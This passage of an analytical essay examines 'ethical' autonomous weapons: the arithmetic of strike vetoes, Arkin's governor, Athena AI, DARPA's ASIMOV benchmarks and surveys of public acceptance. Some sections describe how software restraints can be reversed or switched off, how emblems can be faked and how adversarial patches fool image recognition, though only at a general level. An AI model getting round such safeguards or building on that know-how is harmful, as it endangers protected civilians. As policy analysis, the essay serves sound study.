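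The left side is the factor by which the number of protected objects in the line of fire has increased. With a detection rate of 80%, the right side is 5. In the example, the number of strikes doubles and the share heading for something protected triples, so the factor is 6. Because this exceeds 5, more protected objects are hit than before the veto was added.

The threshold rises steeply as detection improves, from 2 at a detection rate of 50% to 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. This is a problem for arguments against vetoes that rely entirely on changes in behaviour, because it is hard to imagine a veto making commanders and their staff a hundred times more dangerous. Critics of a veto that really caught 99% of protected objects would need an objection that does not depend on the number of casualties.

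But the formula should use the rate at which the veto catches protected objects that people have already missed, not the rate a manufacturer would measure on a test range. People tend to miss objects that are hard to make out. Devitt and colleagues mention night, dust and cloud, and point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to pick out a coloured marking. A weapon with a similar sensor would have the same trouble. The rate must also include protected people and objects that the veto does not look for. If it catches 80% of marked objects, but half of the protected objects in the line of fire are unmarked, the effective rate is 40% and the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7. Doubling the number of strikes would then wipe out the gain even if staff checked as carefully as before.

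However, the software's effective detection rate may rise as human checking gets worse. The additional mistakes that careless staff let through will include obvious ones, such as a strike on a large hospital with a red cross on the roof, and the software should catch a larger share of these than of the difficult cases.

False alarms can also weaken the veto's protection. Suppose the software wrongly detects something protected in 1% of lawful strikes. It then cancels about ten of the 980 lawful strikes in the first 1,000, and a commander who has lost several of them to ambulances that weren't there will want a way to override the veto. If staff switch it off for a random quarter of strikes, it stops 12 of the 20 unlawful strikes instead of 16, which leaves eight, and the break-even factor drops from 5 to 2.5.

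Only evidence about how people behave, not the arithmetic, can show whether commanders would order more strikes or staff would check less.

### Whether the restraint stays in place

A veto is software, so somebody can change it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed that a small change can turn a helpful machine into a harmful one. They used two toy-sized humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which button was right, while the other, the assistant, did know. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where each action would leave both robots, scored the outcomes, and chose the action with the highest score.

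For each action n, the software calculated how good the outcome would be for the "human", $q_{n,h}$, and for the assistant itself, $q_{n,e}$. A single line of code determined which of these counted:

- helpful robot: $q_n = q_{n,h}$
- competitive robot: $q_n = q_{n,e}$
- aggressive robot: $q_n = -q_{n,h}$

The three versions of the code differed in only one line. In the first, the assistant waved its arms to redirect the "human" whenever the "human" headed for the wrong button. In the second, it ignored the "human" and went to the right button itself. In the third, it waited until the "human" was approaching the right button and then pointed to the wrong one.

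Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones, since a machine that can work out what would help a person can also work out what would hurt them. They still favour ethical robots, but think engineering alone cannot prevent misuse, so legislation is needed. Their experiment shows that turning an ethical robot into an unethical one is technically trivial, but not how often anyone would do it, because the researchers altered their own robot on purpose. The "human" was also programmed to follow the assistant robot's pointing, even when that robot was aggressive.

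This carries over to a veto-only weapon less than one might expect, because the assistant could choose among five actions, while the veto can only continue or abort. Deleting the veto leaves an ordinary missile. Reversing it produces a missile that aborts unless it detects a red cross. Such a missile would be vile to build, but it would still fly only to targets that people had selected, and it would carry out no attack that the plain missile would not have carried out. The subset argument therefore holds even after sabotage, provided that nobody was relying on the veto. If staff had approved a riskier strike because they expected the veto to abort any attack on an ambulance, removing it would leave the ambulance worse off than if the weapon had never had a veto.

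A governed robot is much more exposed to the loss of its governor. If the governor is removed, the robot still picks its own targets, with nothing to restrain it, even though the people who fielded it accepted it because it had a governor.

Someone could also put a veto's software for recognizing red crosses into a drone that targets them, and Galliott and Scholz want to publish such software so that others can test and adopt it. This risk deserves some weight, but perhaps not much, because the emblem is meant to be conspicuous and forces that want to bomb hospitals can already find them. Devitt and colleagues cite *New York Times* reporting that Russia and Syria intentionally attacked medical facilities.

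Vanderelst and Winfield consider a safeguard in which a robot must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They doubt it would stop a determined designer or hacker. It would also be poorly suited to a missile, because the veto is most useful when the missile has lost contact with its operators. An authentication check before launch would be more practical, but it would not stop the owner from officially removing the veto.

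The military force that owns the weapon may be the most likely to remove its veto. Hinck and colleagues warn that a force could disable the protective feature and blame a software failure, which would be believable because all software sometimes fails. Galliott and Scholz propose that the weapon log its decisions. But a log stored in a missile is likely to be destroyed in the strikes that investigators would most want to examine, so the weapon would have to transmit it before impact.

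Armed forces sometimes resist restraints in the software they use. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank paper from April 2026, discusses the dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic over the safety guardrails on its model Claude. The paper attributes the dispute to accountability being treated as an operational liability, and predicts similar tensions elsewhere. It also argues that ethical constraints adopted by only one side burden that side without delivering the humanitarian benefits that would justify the burden, unless verifiable international commitments accompany them. That seems too pessimistic about a veto, because an ambulance crew benefits when a veto stops a missile from hitting it, whether or not the other side's missiles have one. But the paper is probably right about the incentive, since a force that loses lawful strikes to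 its own veto, while its enemy loses none, has a standing reason to turn the veto off.

### Fake emblems

An enemy who learns that a red cross stops missiles has a reason to paint one on military targets. People have misused the emblem for as long as it has existed, but a person who sees a red cross on an obvious ammunition dump can usually tell that it is being misused. Hinck and colleagues worry that an emblem that halts weapons automatically would invite more misuse because the misuse would work better.

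Galliott and Scholz reply that faking the emblem is illegal, and that staff who know about a fake can still approve the strike, since the weapon aborts only for protected objects that staff did not expect. They add that fakes might make it easier to tell military from civilian sites, because staff could ask the Red Cross about a suspicious site and a new red cross would stand out in wide-area surveillance.

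This reply works reasonably well for buildings, which staff can study for days before an attack, but less well for anything that moves. If a lorry first displays a red cross after the missile has been launched, the weapon will treat it as an unexpected protected object and spare it, as designed. Legal prohibition helps only a little, since Galliott and Scholz themselves accept that many fighters ignore the law.

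A successful fake emblem does not refute the claim that a veto adds protection, because it stops a lawful strike without killing a civilian. But commanders who keep losing strikes to fakes will start treating more emblems as expected, or switch the veto off, which endangers civilians because genuine ambulances then lose the protection. Hinck and colleagues note that misuse of the traditional emblem can cause a public backlash and weaken respect for it.

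A more sophisticated weapon could try to detect fake emblems. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software should check for the outline of a tank under the red cross, and for other evidence, such as whether the vehicle carries an official beacon or whether satellite images show troops massing nearby. The outline is a very good test because few ambulances look like tanks. The beacon is a worse test because a real ambulance may have a broken beacon or none at all. A weapon that treats a missing beacon as evidence of fraud will sometimes kill a real ambulance's crew. The more evidence the weapon requires before it accepts an emblem, the more genuine emblems it will reject.

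Hinck and colleagues propose making the emblem harder to fake. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. The weapon would use the signal to work out the hospital's position, look that position up in a database, and then query an electronic tag on the site. If the tag responded correctly, the weapon would abandon the attack. A neutral body such as the ICRC could issue digital certificates, similar to those browsers use to verify websites, and could revoke the certificate of anyone who misused it. One practical obstacle is that a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a simple unpowered tag holds about one.

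Deliberate interference is a more serious problem, because an attacker could jam the hospital's signal. A veto-only weapon strikes unless it detects something protected, so jamming would leave the hospital as exposed as if it had no beacon. Hinck and colleagues would let a person decide when the weapon can't reach the database or the signals are unclear, but that requires a working link, which a distant missile may not have.

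Beacons of this kind would not suit wounded soldiers or mobile medics, so for them Hinck and colleagues propose that manufacturers put tags in all hand-held weapons and that autonomous weapons spare anybody without a tag. The great advantage of this scheme is that doubt leads to restraint. But every country would have to refit its existing rifles, and any fighter could gain protection by removing the tag.

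### Deceiving image recognition

An enemy can also try to fool the software without fooling people. If the software misses a real emblem, the strike proceeds as it would have without a veto. If it detects a false one, the weapon cancels a lawful strike. Deception therefore lowers the detection rate in the formula or raises the number of false alarms. This makes the veto less beneficial, but it leaves protected people worse off than having no veto only if commanders or their staff have changed their behaviour because they trust the veto.

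The disagreement about stop signs that Galliott and Scholz discussed has moved on since 2018. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests on sign-recognition systems in commercially sold cars. Certain deceptions worked every time against particular functions of particular products, but the success rate across all the products was far below the average of about 52% reported in the original academic papers. The academic results therefore overstated the danger to a typical product. For a weapon, a low average success rate offers little reassurance, because an enemy needs to defeat only the missile it faces.

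Defences against adversarial patches have improved but are still not dependable. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared a range of them using printed patches and a phone camera. The patches became less effective as the camera moved away, and the defences' performance varied with the viewing angle and the light. The longest distance tested was nine metres. A missile would first view its target from much further away, which should help it, but it then closes in very fast.

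*ARMOR* (2026) describes a method of training software to detect objects from the air even when someone has tried to disguise them. On a physically disguised object, an ordinary model had a detection confidence of 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a model with routine extra training and 0.75 for the model hardened with this method. But the hardened model did worse than the ordinary ones on undisguised objects blurred by motion. The researchers produced the blur with palm-sized toy cars, so the result may not transfer to a missile. If it did, a veto hardened against deception would miss more undisguised ambulances, and most strikes will involve no attempt at disguise.

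Results like these make a single detection rate for a veto misleading. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may jam less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp or a sandy desert. Imagine a veto that catches 95% of protected objects in open country by day and 30% in a smoky city at night. In open country, the number of protected objects in the line of fire would have to grow 20-fold to cancel the veto's benefit. In the city, an increase of about 40% would cancel it. If commanders trusted the veto because of its daytime record and ordered twice as many night strikes in the city, hospitals and ambulances there would be in more danger than before the veto was introduced.

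## What is claimed when a weapon is called ethical

The critics first argue that the word "ethical" describes only what a weapon's designers hope for. Sharkey made this case in 2012 in his call for a prohibition, and he and Suchman developed it a year later. Assessing this claim requires asking whether the word misdescribes the machine and whether it misleads anyone who matters.

### Wishful mnemonics

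The phrase "wishful mnemonics" comes from Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist who worried that AI researchers would discredit their own field. A programmer might name a routine for processing sentences UNDERSTAND. The name doesn't change how the routine runs, but it makes it easy to believe that the program understands what it reads. McDermott warned that the programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested renaming the routine G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing.

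Sharkey and Suchman apply a similar test to Arkin's "guilt", the running total that can disable a robot's weapons, and suggest "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. After the simulated helicopter killed two civilians, an engineer could report that its guilt rose to 57.75 and it gave up its guided bombs, or that its weapons disabler reached 57.75 and switched them off. Both reports describe the same event in the software, but only the first suggests that the helicopter knows it has done something wrong. Sharkey argues that guilt requires at least an awareness of one's responsibilities and the capacity to bear them, which a number lacks.

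Sharkey calls such words Trojan horses because once readers accept that a robot has something called guilt, they find it natural to talk about its emotions, and then about those emotions guiding its moral judgment. Arkin did some of this himself when he wrote that a robot made to obey the laws of war "does exhibit compassion" for civilians and the wounded. Sharkey replied that this is like calling his refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food. He also pointed out that the Pentagon official who praised robots for feeling no hunger or fear could have said the same of a landmine or a washing machine.

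Sharkey and Suchman also argue that if lawmakers and commanders believe robots have guilt and compassion to guide them, they may conclude that engineers are about to solve the problem of unlawful killing in war and that a ban would only get in the way. They would rather spend the money on finding out when soldiers' own legal and ethical reasoning fails, and on better training and closer monitoring.

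If engineers called the ethical governor a "strike filter", it would still be plausible that a robot with the filter carries out fewer unlawful attacks than the same robot without it, but it would sound odd to call the robot humane. The renaming test therefore does not show that the governor is useless. A defender who cares only about the number of unlawful attacks could accept the new name without weakening their argument.

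The claim about lawmakers has less support. Sharkey and Suchman write that the effect on them is "not difficult to imagine", which is true but doesn't show that it happens. Sharkey's most vivid examples of people treating robots as living things involve soldiers. Some took their bomb-disposal robots fishing and put a rod in the gripper. A US colonel stopped a test in which a mine-clearing robot lost a leg each time it stamped on a mine, because he felt the test was inhumane. But neither story involves an ethical label, and the soldiers controlled the bomb-disposal robots themselves. People evidently sympathize with some machines whatever engineers call them, so better names would remove only part of the problem.

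### The legal scholars who cited Arkin

Sharkey documents one case in which experts overestimated Arkin's governor. In 2012 the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued against a ban in "Law and Ethics of Robot Soldiers". They wrote that leading roboticists were working on algorithms to capture distinction and proportionality. According to Sharkey, the only roboticist they cited was Arkin, who discussed both principles but was not doing research on either. His proposed governor would act on information from systems that other people had yet to develop. It had no direct access to sensors and no means of telling "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank.

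On distinction, Sharkey's criticism holds up, since Arkin's simulations supplied the governor with the facts about each scene.

Sharkey is a little harsh on proportionality. He separates an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is how to do the least harm once somebody has decided to attack, and the US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where the software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all of them. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve. The governor's search for a less harmful release point addressed the easy problem, but for the hard one it had only hypothetical harm limits. Anyone who took the article to mean that engineers were making progress on the hard problem would have been wrong.

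The case does not show that the word "ethical" caused the mistake. The work Anderson and Waxman cited was called "Governing Lethal Behavior", and scholars can misjudge a research project's progress regardless of the words it uses. They also made their claim conditional, writing that such machines would reduce harm to civilians "if successful". The error appeared in an academic article, so it is still unclear whether any legislator or defence ministry acted on it.

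### What defenders mean by the word

Defenders can answer that "explicit ethical agent" is a technical term, which in Moor's scheme implies no conscience. Computer scientists often give everyday words technical meanings. For example, a "greedy" algorithm picks whatever looks best at each step, and the name doesn't imply that it has desires. Galliott and Scholz themselves do not expect machines to be morally responsible in the near term.

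This is a good defense of a paper written for other engineers, but it is less convincing when the claim compares machines with people. Arkin wrote that he was convinced robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". That comparison makes sense only if "ethically" means the same thing for both. He may have meant that robots would break the laws of war less often, which researchers could test. But many readers will take him to mean that robots have better moral character. Sharkey observes that Arkin could have claimed that people might use robots more ethically, but chose to credit the robots.

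Sharkey uses a thermostat to distinguish operational morality, the ethical use of machines by people, from functional morality, which would be a machine's own capacity to make moral decisions. The owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating, and elderly residents get hypothermia. The law then forces him to install a thermostat that keeps the building at a safe temperature. It would be strange to call the thermostat ethical, or to accuse it of wrongdoing if somebody changed the setting. The people who had it installed made the moral decision. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took a similar view when it discussed Arkin's work in 2012. It warned that treating unmanned systems as able to reason about morality distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement.

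The governor does more than a thermostat, since it applies explicit rules and reports which one a strike would have broken. This may make the machine's decisions much easier to check, but the people who wrote the rules still decided what counts as wrong. The technical term is therefore defensible as long as its definition comes with it, but advertisements and press releases rarely include the definition.

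### Athena AI: ethics as a selling point

Someone who calls a military product ethical may be praising the firm that makes it, the decisions of the people who use it, or the machine itself. Only praise of the machine amounts to calling the weapon an ethical agent.

Athena AI is Australian software, sold by a company of the same name, that helps soldiers identify people and places they must not attack. In *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, Bradley (2021) reports two claims by the software's developer, Stephen Bornstein, about the company and how it works. Bornstein said that "Ethics is 100 per cent at the heart of what we're doing" and that some of the best ethicists in the world had helped write the product's legal and ethical framework before his team coded any algorithms.

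*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI as software that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator that a person or object cannot be targeted. The project took its ethical foundations from Galliott and Scholz's 2018 proposal, and its list resembles theirs. But a MinAI weapon would abort an attack by itself, while Athena AI warns a person, who then decides, so on this description it is neither an autonomous weapon nor a veto-only weapon.

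The development process was fairly thorough, which supports the claim that the firm took care. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios involving difficult decisions made with limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human factors then worked with the team on a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept a table of ethical risks that named the person responsible for dealing with each one.

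Roberson and colleagues do not show that soldiers make better decisions when they use Athena AI's software. The project made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator, but the paper reports no detection rates and no comparison of operators with and without the software. It describes testing as still to come or under way. Roberson and colleagues also have an interest in the product, because one co-author made it and several others worked for the government-funded centre that supported it. They write that the reputation Athena AI built through this process "has led to business growth". This is the firm's own account, but it is unusually direct evidence that a reputation for ethics can help to sell military software.

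Bradley writes that the technology is meant to prevent casualties rather than cause them, but in 2023 Declassified Australia's *KILLING BY ALGORITHM* described Athena AI as a joint venture of two Queensland arms companies. Cyborg Dynamics, Bornstein's firm, was helping to develop an armed ground vehicle called the Warfighter. Skyborne Technologies was developing the Cerberus GLH, a grenade-firing drone that soldiers carry in a backpack. Red Cat, whose drones help protect US bases and patrol borders, was using Athena AI's capabilities. Matilda Byrne, who wrote the article and coordinates the Australian branch of Stop Killer Robots, describes the software as a system for tracking, identifying and selecting targets, and as a dangerous step towards fully autonomous weapons.

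The two descriptions are mostly compatible. Bornstein demonstrated the software by pointing out a child, a person with a gun and a person with a red cross. Those labels could help a soldier spare the child or help a weapon find the person with the gun. Roberson and colleagues themselves call the product a tool for evaluating targeting, and it displays the probability of blast damage as well as the presence of protected people. This doesn't make the firm's statements about its ethics false, but a customer reassured by them may be buying one part of a system that goes on to attack people.

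### ASIMOV: measuring ethical readiness

The US military has tried to measure how ethically a weapon behaves. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, named its programme Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), after the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, held by CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The contractors would develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. The agency stated that the programme would not build weapons, develop autonomous systems or design algorithms for them.

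Under DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), each contractor builds a "reference", a system of tests and scores. The reference evaluates an "approach" (a piece of weapons software) in an "instance" (a particular situation). In the depot example, the approach would be the drone's targeting software, and the instance might be a strike during which an ambulance drives up. A simulator generates many variations of the instance.

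A government team then measures what fraction of situations and software the reference can score, and how much small changes, such as the ambulance arriving ten seconds later, affect the score. In the second phase, the contractors simplify their references while keeping 90% of that coverage. DARPA compares the hoped-for result to technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s. A weapon might be rated level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

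Such scores would mostly leave out how well a weapon perceives its surroundings. DARPA writes that it wants to understand how weapons reason about ethically complex situations, rather than how well their algorithms detect and recognize objects. So a weapon could earn a high readiness level and still misidentify the ambulance as a delivery van. The government may collect real sensor data in the second phase, but mainly to see how closely the simulated scenes match reality.

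A machine could also score well because of its developers' good conduct. DARPA bases the scores on five Pentagon principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In the call's examples, developers meet the "equitable" principle by taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, and the "traceable" principle by using methods other people can audit. The assessment also covers adherence to the commander's intent, which DARPA calls a key facet of the programme. A commander's intent can be unlawful, so a weapon that always followed it would not necessarily be behaving ethically.

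T. J. Klausutis, DARPA's programme manager, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said that nobody knew whether it was possible. McDermott objected to names that disguise an aspiration as an achievement, and Klausutis openly presented this work as an aspiration. But DARPA's announcement refers less cautiously to the "ethical ability" of autonomous systems, as though machines had such an ability and the only question were how much. Similarly, in Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales project, talks about evaluating "the specific ethical readiness of particular systems for the battlefield".

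The call also says that quantitative standards would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy", and compares them to the standards that preceded the spread of Bluetooth and mobile phones. The hope of legitimation is explicit, but it need not be sinister. People ought to trust a weapon more if a sound test shows that it spares civilians, though the benchmark would have to measure whether it does.

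The philosopher Peter Asaro, vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, doubts that any benchmark could measure ethics, which he told The New Republic "isn't quantitative". He argues that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them, whereas an AI can practise chess billions of times. He is probably right about character, but ASIMOV could succeed without measuring it. An examiner can learn something useful about a driver from a driving test without learning whether he is a good man. The danger is that officials would read a high score as a sign of good character, and a phrase like "ethical readiness" makes that more likely. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, described a more modest aim to the magazine. She said that DARPA was not assuming a computer could capture ethics, and that it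 would be useful to show more definitively whether one can.

Other critics objected to the choice of contractors. DARPA's budget request allotted the programme $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, and some of the money went to the weapons makers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a rejected team compared this to a headline in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. When Asaro was asked whether it worried him that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied that "they do anyway". DARPA did include some safeguards, which should make it harder for a contractor to design a test that favours its own products. A government team evaluates the benchmarks, a separate group advises on ethics and law, and DARPA intends to open the tools to outside testers.

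In January 2026 the programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still described the benchmarks as yet to be developed and gave no results. DARPA planned for 24 months of work, so if the contractors began when it announced the contracts, they would finish around the end of 2026.

### Morality aboard drones

By 2026 the idea of a moral machine had reached a wider public. In June the *Guardian* reported on whether drones could have a built-in sense of morality. *Drones autónomos con licencia para matar*, a Spanish article in El HuffPost that draws on the *Guardian*'s interviews, says that more than a hundred American and European start-ups are developing software platforms for drones.

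One prominent supporter is Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He has since changed his mind. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published in Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, he writes that it should be possible "to train an AI to act ethically". Commanders would assign weights to considerations such as military effect, civilian harm and confidence in the intelligence. The software would look for the best trade-off and log how it reached it.

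Omand says that such machines would not be moral agents "in any philosophically robust sense", and that people would do the moral reasoning and encode it in advance. But he also writes of "systems that can reason morally", and the essay's introduction mentions weapons with "a moral compass". These phrases credit the drone with moral reasoning that his more careful account credits to the commanders. If someone as careful as Omand uses both descriptions, sales staff and ministers will probably do so too.

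Omand attributes his change of mind to generative AI, AI agents and AI that can write complex code. These large advances count against some of the early criticism. Sharkey and Suchman's prediction that robots might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within 50 years now looks too pessimistic. But Omand cites no trial in which a weapon distinguished civilians from fighters in a crowded city. He infers from general progress that engineers can solve this particular problem, much as Anderson and Waxman did in 2012, though he can point to far more progress.

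Zee Talat, a machine-learning specialist at the University of Edinburgh, told the *Guardian* that generative AI tends towards the most probable response, which may not be the moral one. This is an objection to using a language model to decide whether a drone should fire. It is a weaker objection to Omand's proposal, in which commanders would choose the weights. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey asked whether people understand morality well enough to encode it, and this question does apply to the weights. The law does not specify how much military effect outweighs a civilian death, so somebody would have to choose a number.

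### Who or what gets the credit

| Claim | What it calls ethical | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Bornstein: ethics is at the heart of Athena AI's work | The firm | A 70-page framework and regular reviews |
| Roberson and colleagues: Athena AI improves ethical decision making | The user's decision | Software that flags protected people and objects, with no results from operators in 2022 |
| DARPA: benchmarks can measure the ethical ability of autonomous systems | The machine, and partly its developers | No results as of January 2026 |
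| Omand: people can train an AI to act ethically | The machine's conduct, under weights that commanders set | General progress in AI |
| Arkin: robots can perform more ethically than soldiers | The machine | Simulations that supplied the governor with the facts |

The strongest claims about ethical machines come from a roboticist, a research agency and a retired official, none of whom was selling a weapon. The company with a product to sell mostly credits the ethics to itself and its users. Roberson and colleagues say that the team "encoded ethical and legal principles" in the software, but they insist that humans bear responsibility for the decisions. Sharkey and Suchman's account therefore fits the language of military research better than it fits this company's marketing.

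Other manufacturers don't mention ethics when they describe what their weapons do. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the area his customers select, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". An army at war evidently let the drones select human targets without needing to be told that they were ethical.

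## Whether the claim makes delegation more acceptable

The critics could still be right despite the Bakhmut case, because their argument requires only that the label leads to more delegation than there would have been without it. The label might matter most to people who aren't fighting for their country's survival, such as voters in a country at peace, legislators considering a treaty or officials deciding what to buy.

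### Three steps and the evidence each one needs

The argument makes three causal claims:

1. People accept a weapon more readily when somebody presents it as ethical.
2. Their acceptance rises by more than the machine's abilities warrant.
3. Because of this extra acceptance, armed forces leave more decisions about whom to attack to machines than they otherwise would.

Researchers could test the first claim by describing the same drone, with the same error rate, to two randomly chosen groups, but telling one group that it has an "ethical governor" and the other that it has a "strike filter". If support differed between the groups by more than chance would explain, the wording would have caused the difference.

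Testing the second claim would take a third group, who see how the drone performed in a realistic trial. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of the people who read about a strike filter accept the drone, compared with 50% of those who read about an ethical governor and 42% of those who see the trial results. The "ethical governor" label has then raised acceptance by 20 percentage points, eight more than the drone's performance would justify. If 55% of the third group had accepted the drone, the label would have raised acceptance by five points less than the performance justified.

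Critics who believe that people must choose whom to kill, however well a machine might do it, would reject this calculation and consider all 20 points unjustified. In their view, the second claim depends on a moral premise that no survey can test.

The third claim is the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing what armed forces would have done without the extra acceptance. Historians could look for records in which officials gave a weapon's ethics as a reason for approving it. Researchers could also show serving officers labelled and unlabelled versions of the same proposal and see which they would fund.

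### How much opposition there is to overcome

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale, from not at all to completely appropriate. The uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

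The autonomous defence system came last in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In the other eight countries, people were on average mildly accepting of a machine that kills by itself, though the question didn't mention ethics. The question also described a defensive system, and people might have been less accepting of a drone that goes looking for people to attack.

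Some earlier polls found more opposition. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) cites one in which about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons, and international polls for Human Rights Watch in which about 61% of respondents opposed them. These polls used different questions and samples, so the difference does not show that opinion has softened.

According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), a Gallup poll found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed once people believed another country was working on them. Fear of a rival may well increase support for these weapons more than any label, such as "ethical", could.

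Of the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues examined, the belief that AI benefits society in general best predicted support. For the autonomous defence system, this belief was about four times as strong a predictor as moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. For all six uses combined, moral opposition hardly predicted support at all. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought it was too powerful for their country to go without.

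If these associations are causal, an ethical label might make delegation more acceptable by improving people's opinion of AI, without answering their objections to machines that kill. But the survey measured attitudes only once, so it cannot show that improving people's opinion of AI would change their opinion of weapons. Jungherr and colleagues leave the effects of framing to future research.

### What changes people's minds

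Promises of accuracy do seem to make autonomous weapons more acceptable to people. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate, in which the commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions, which differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in the information given about responsibility for civilian deaths. Participants then said which drone they preferred.

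Participants were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but their support shifted towards it quickly when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target. The researchers found no evidence that explicitly making military leaders responsible for mistakes reduced opposition, and only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed.

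The participants were responding to a stated error risk, and it is reasonable to prefer the drone less likely to hit the wrong people. The result therefore supports the critics' first claim only if people hear "ethical" as a promise of fewer mistakes. They may well hear it that way, especially when a roboticist says that robots can behave more ethically than soldiers. But a manufacturer could get the same benefit by exaggerating its drone's accuracy without mentioning ethics, and renaming the software would not prevent that.

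In Arkin's design, operators type their names to accept responsibility for a mission. The finding about responsibility suggests that this feature would not reassure the public much, even if that is its purpose, as a critic might suspect.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* covered only Americans, and many earlier experiments used terrorists as the enemy, which may have inflated approval. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in *Mind over Metal* in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Their institute, Peace Research Center Prague, reports in a summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. So a claim that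 a weapon makes fewer mistakes would probably persuade people well beyond the United States.

*Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes an American experiment that randomly varied a strike's expected civilian casualties, its effectiveness and the type of weapon. Expected casualties had the largest effect on support, but participants also relied heavily on the weapon's category. If people came to think of "ethical weapons" as a category, such weapons might attract support that their performance did not explain. This is speculative, because the experiment compared types of weapon, not descriptions of the same weapon.

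The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray studied something closer to the mechanism the critics have in mind. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reports their nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce this aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more capable of feeling, and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

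Sharkey objects that words such as "guilt" and "compassion" make a machine seem capable of feeling. If he is right, they address one of the reasons people give for not trusting a machine with moral decisions, without changing the machine. A word like "ethical" might have a similar but weaker effect.

None of these researchers varied the ethical label while keeping the weapon's performance the same. Their results make the critics' first claim plausible but don't measure the label's effect. That effect could even be negative, since plenty of people would find the phrase "ethical killer robot" sinister.

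### Whether a moral machine needs a moral job

Some advocates of machine ethics have hoped that it would increase public acceptance of machines, which is the effect critics fear. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, list public trust among the reasons researchers have given for building moral machines. They reply that acceptance is different from acceptability, and they ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the development process. Trust in the process, for example, would require standards and certificates that outsiders could check.

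Winfield, who builds ethical robots and has shown how easily someone could turn one into an aggressive robot, is sceptical that moral machines will increase public trust. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which collects replies from eight contributors, he says nobody will know without proper field trials. He suggests that an elderly person might come to trust a care robot because it consistently did what she expected, but he doubts that this would have much to do with its ethics.

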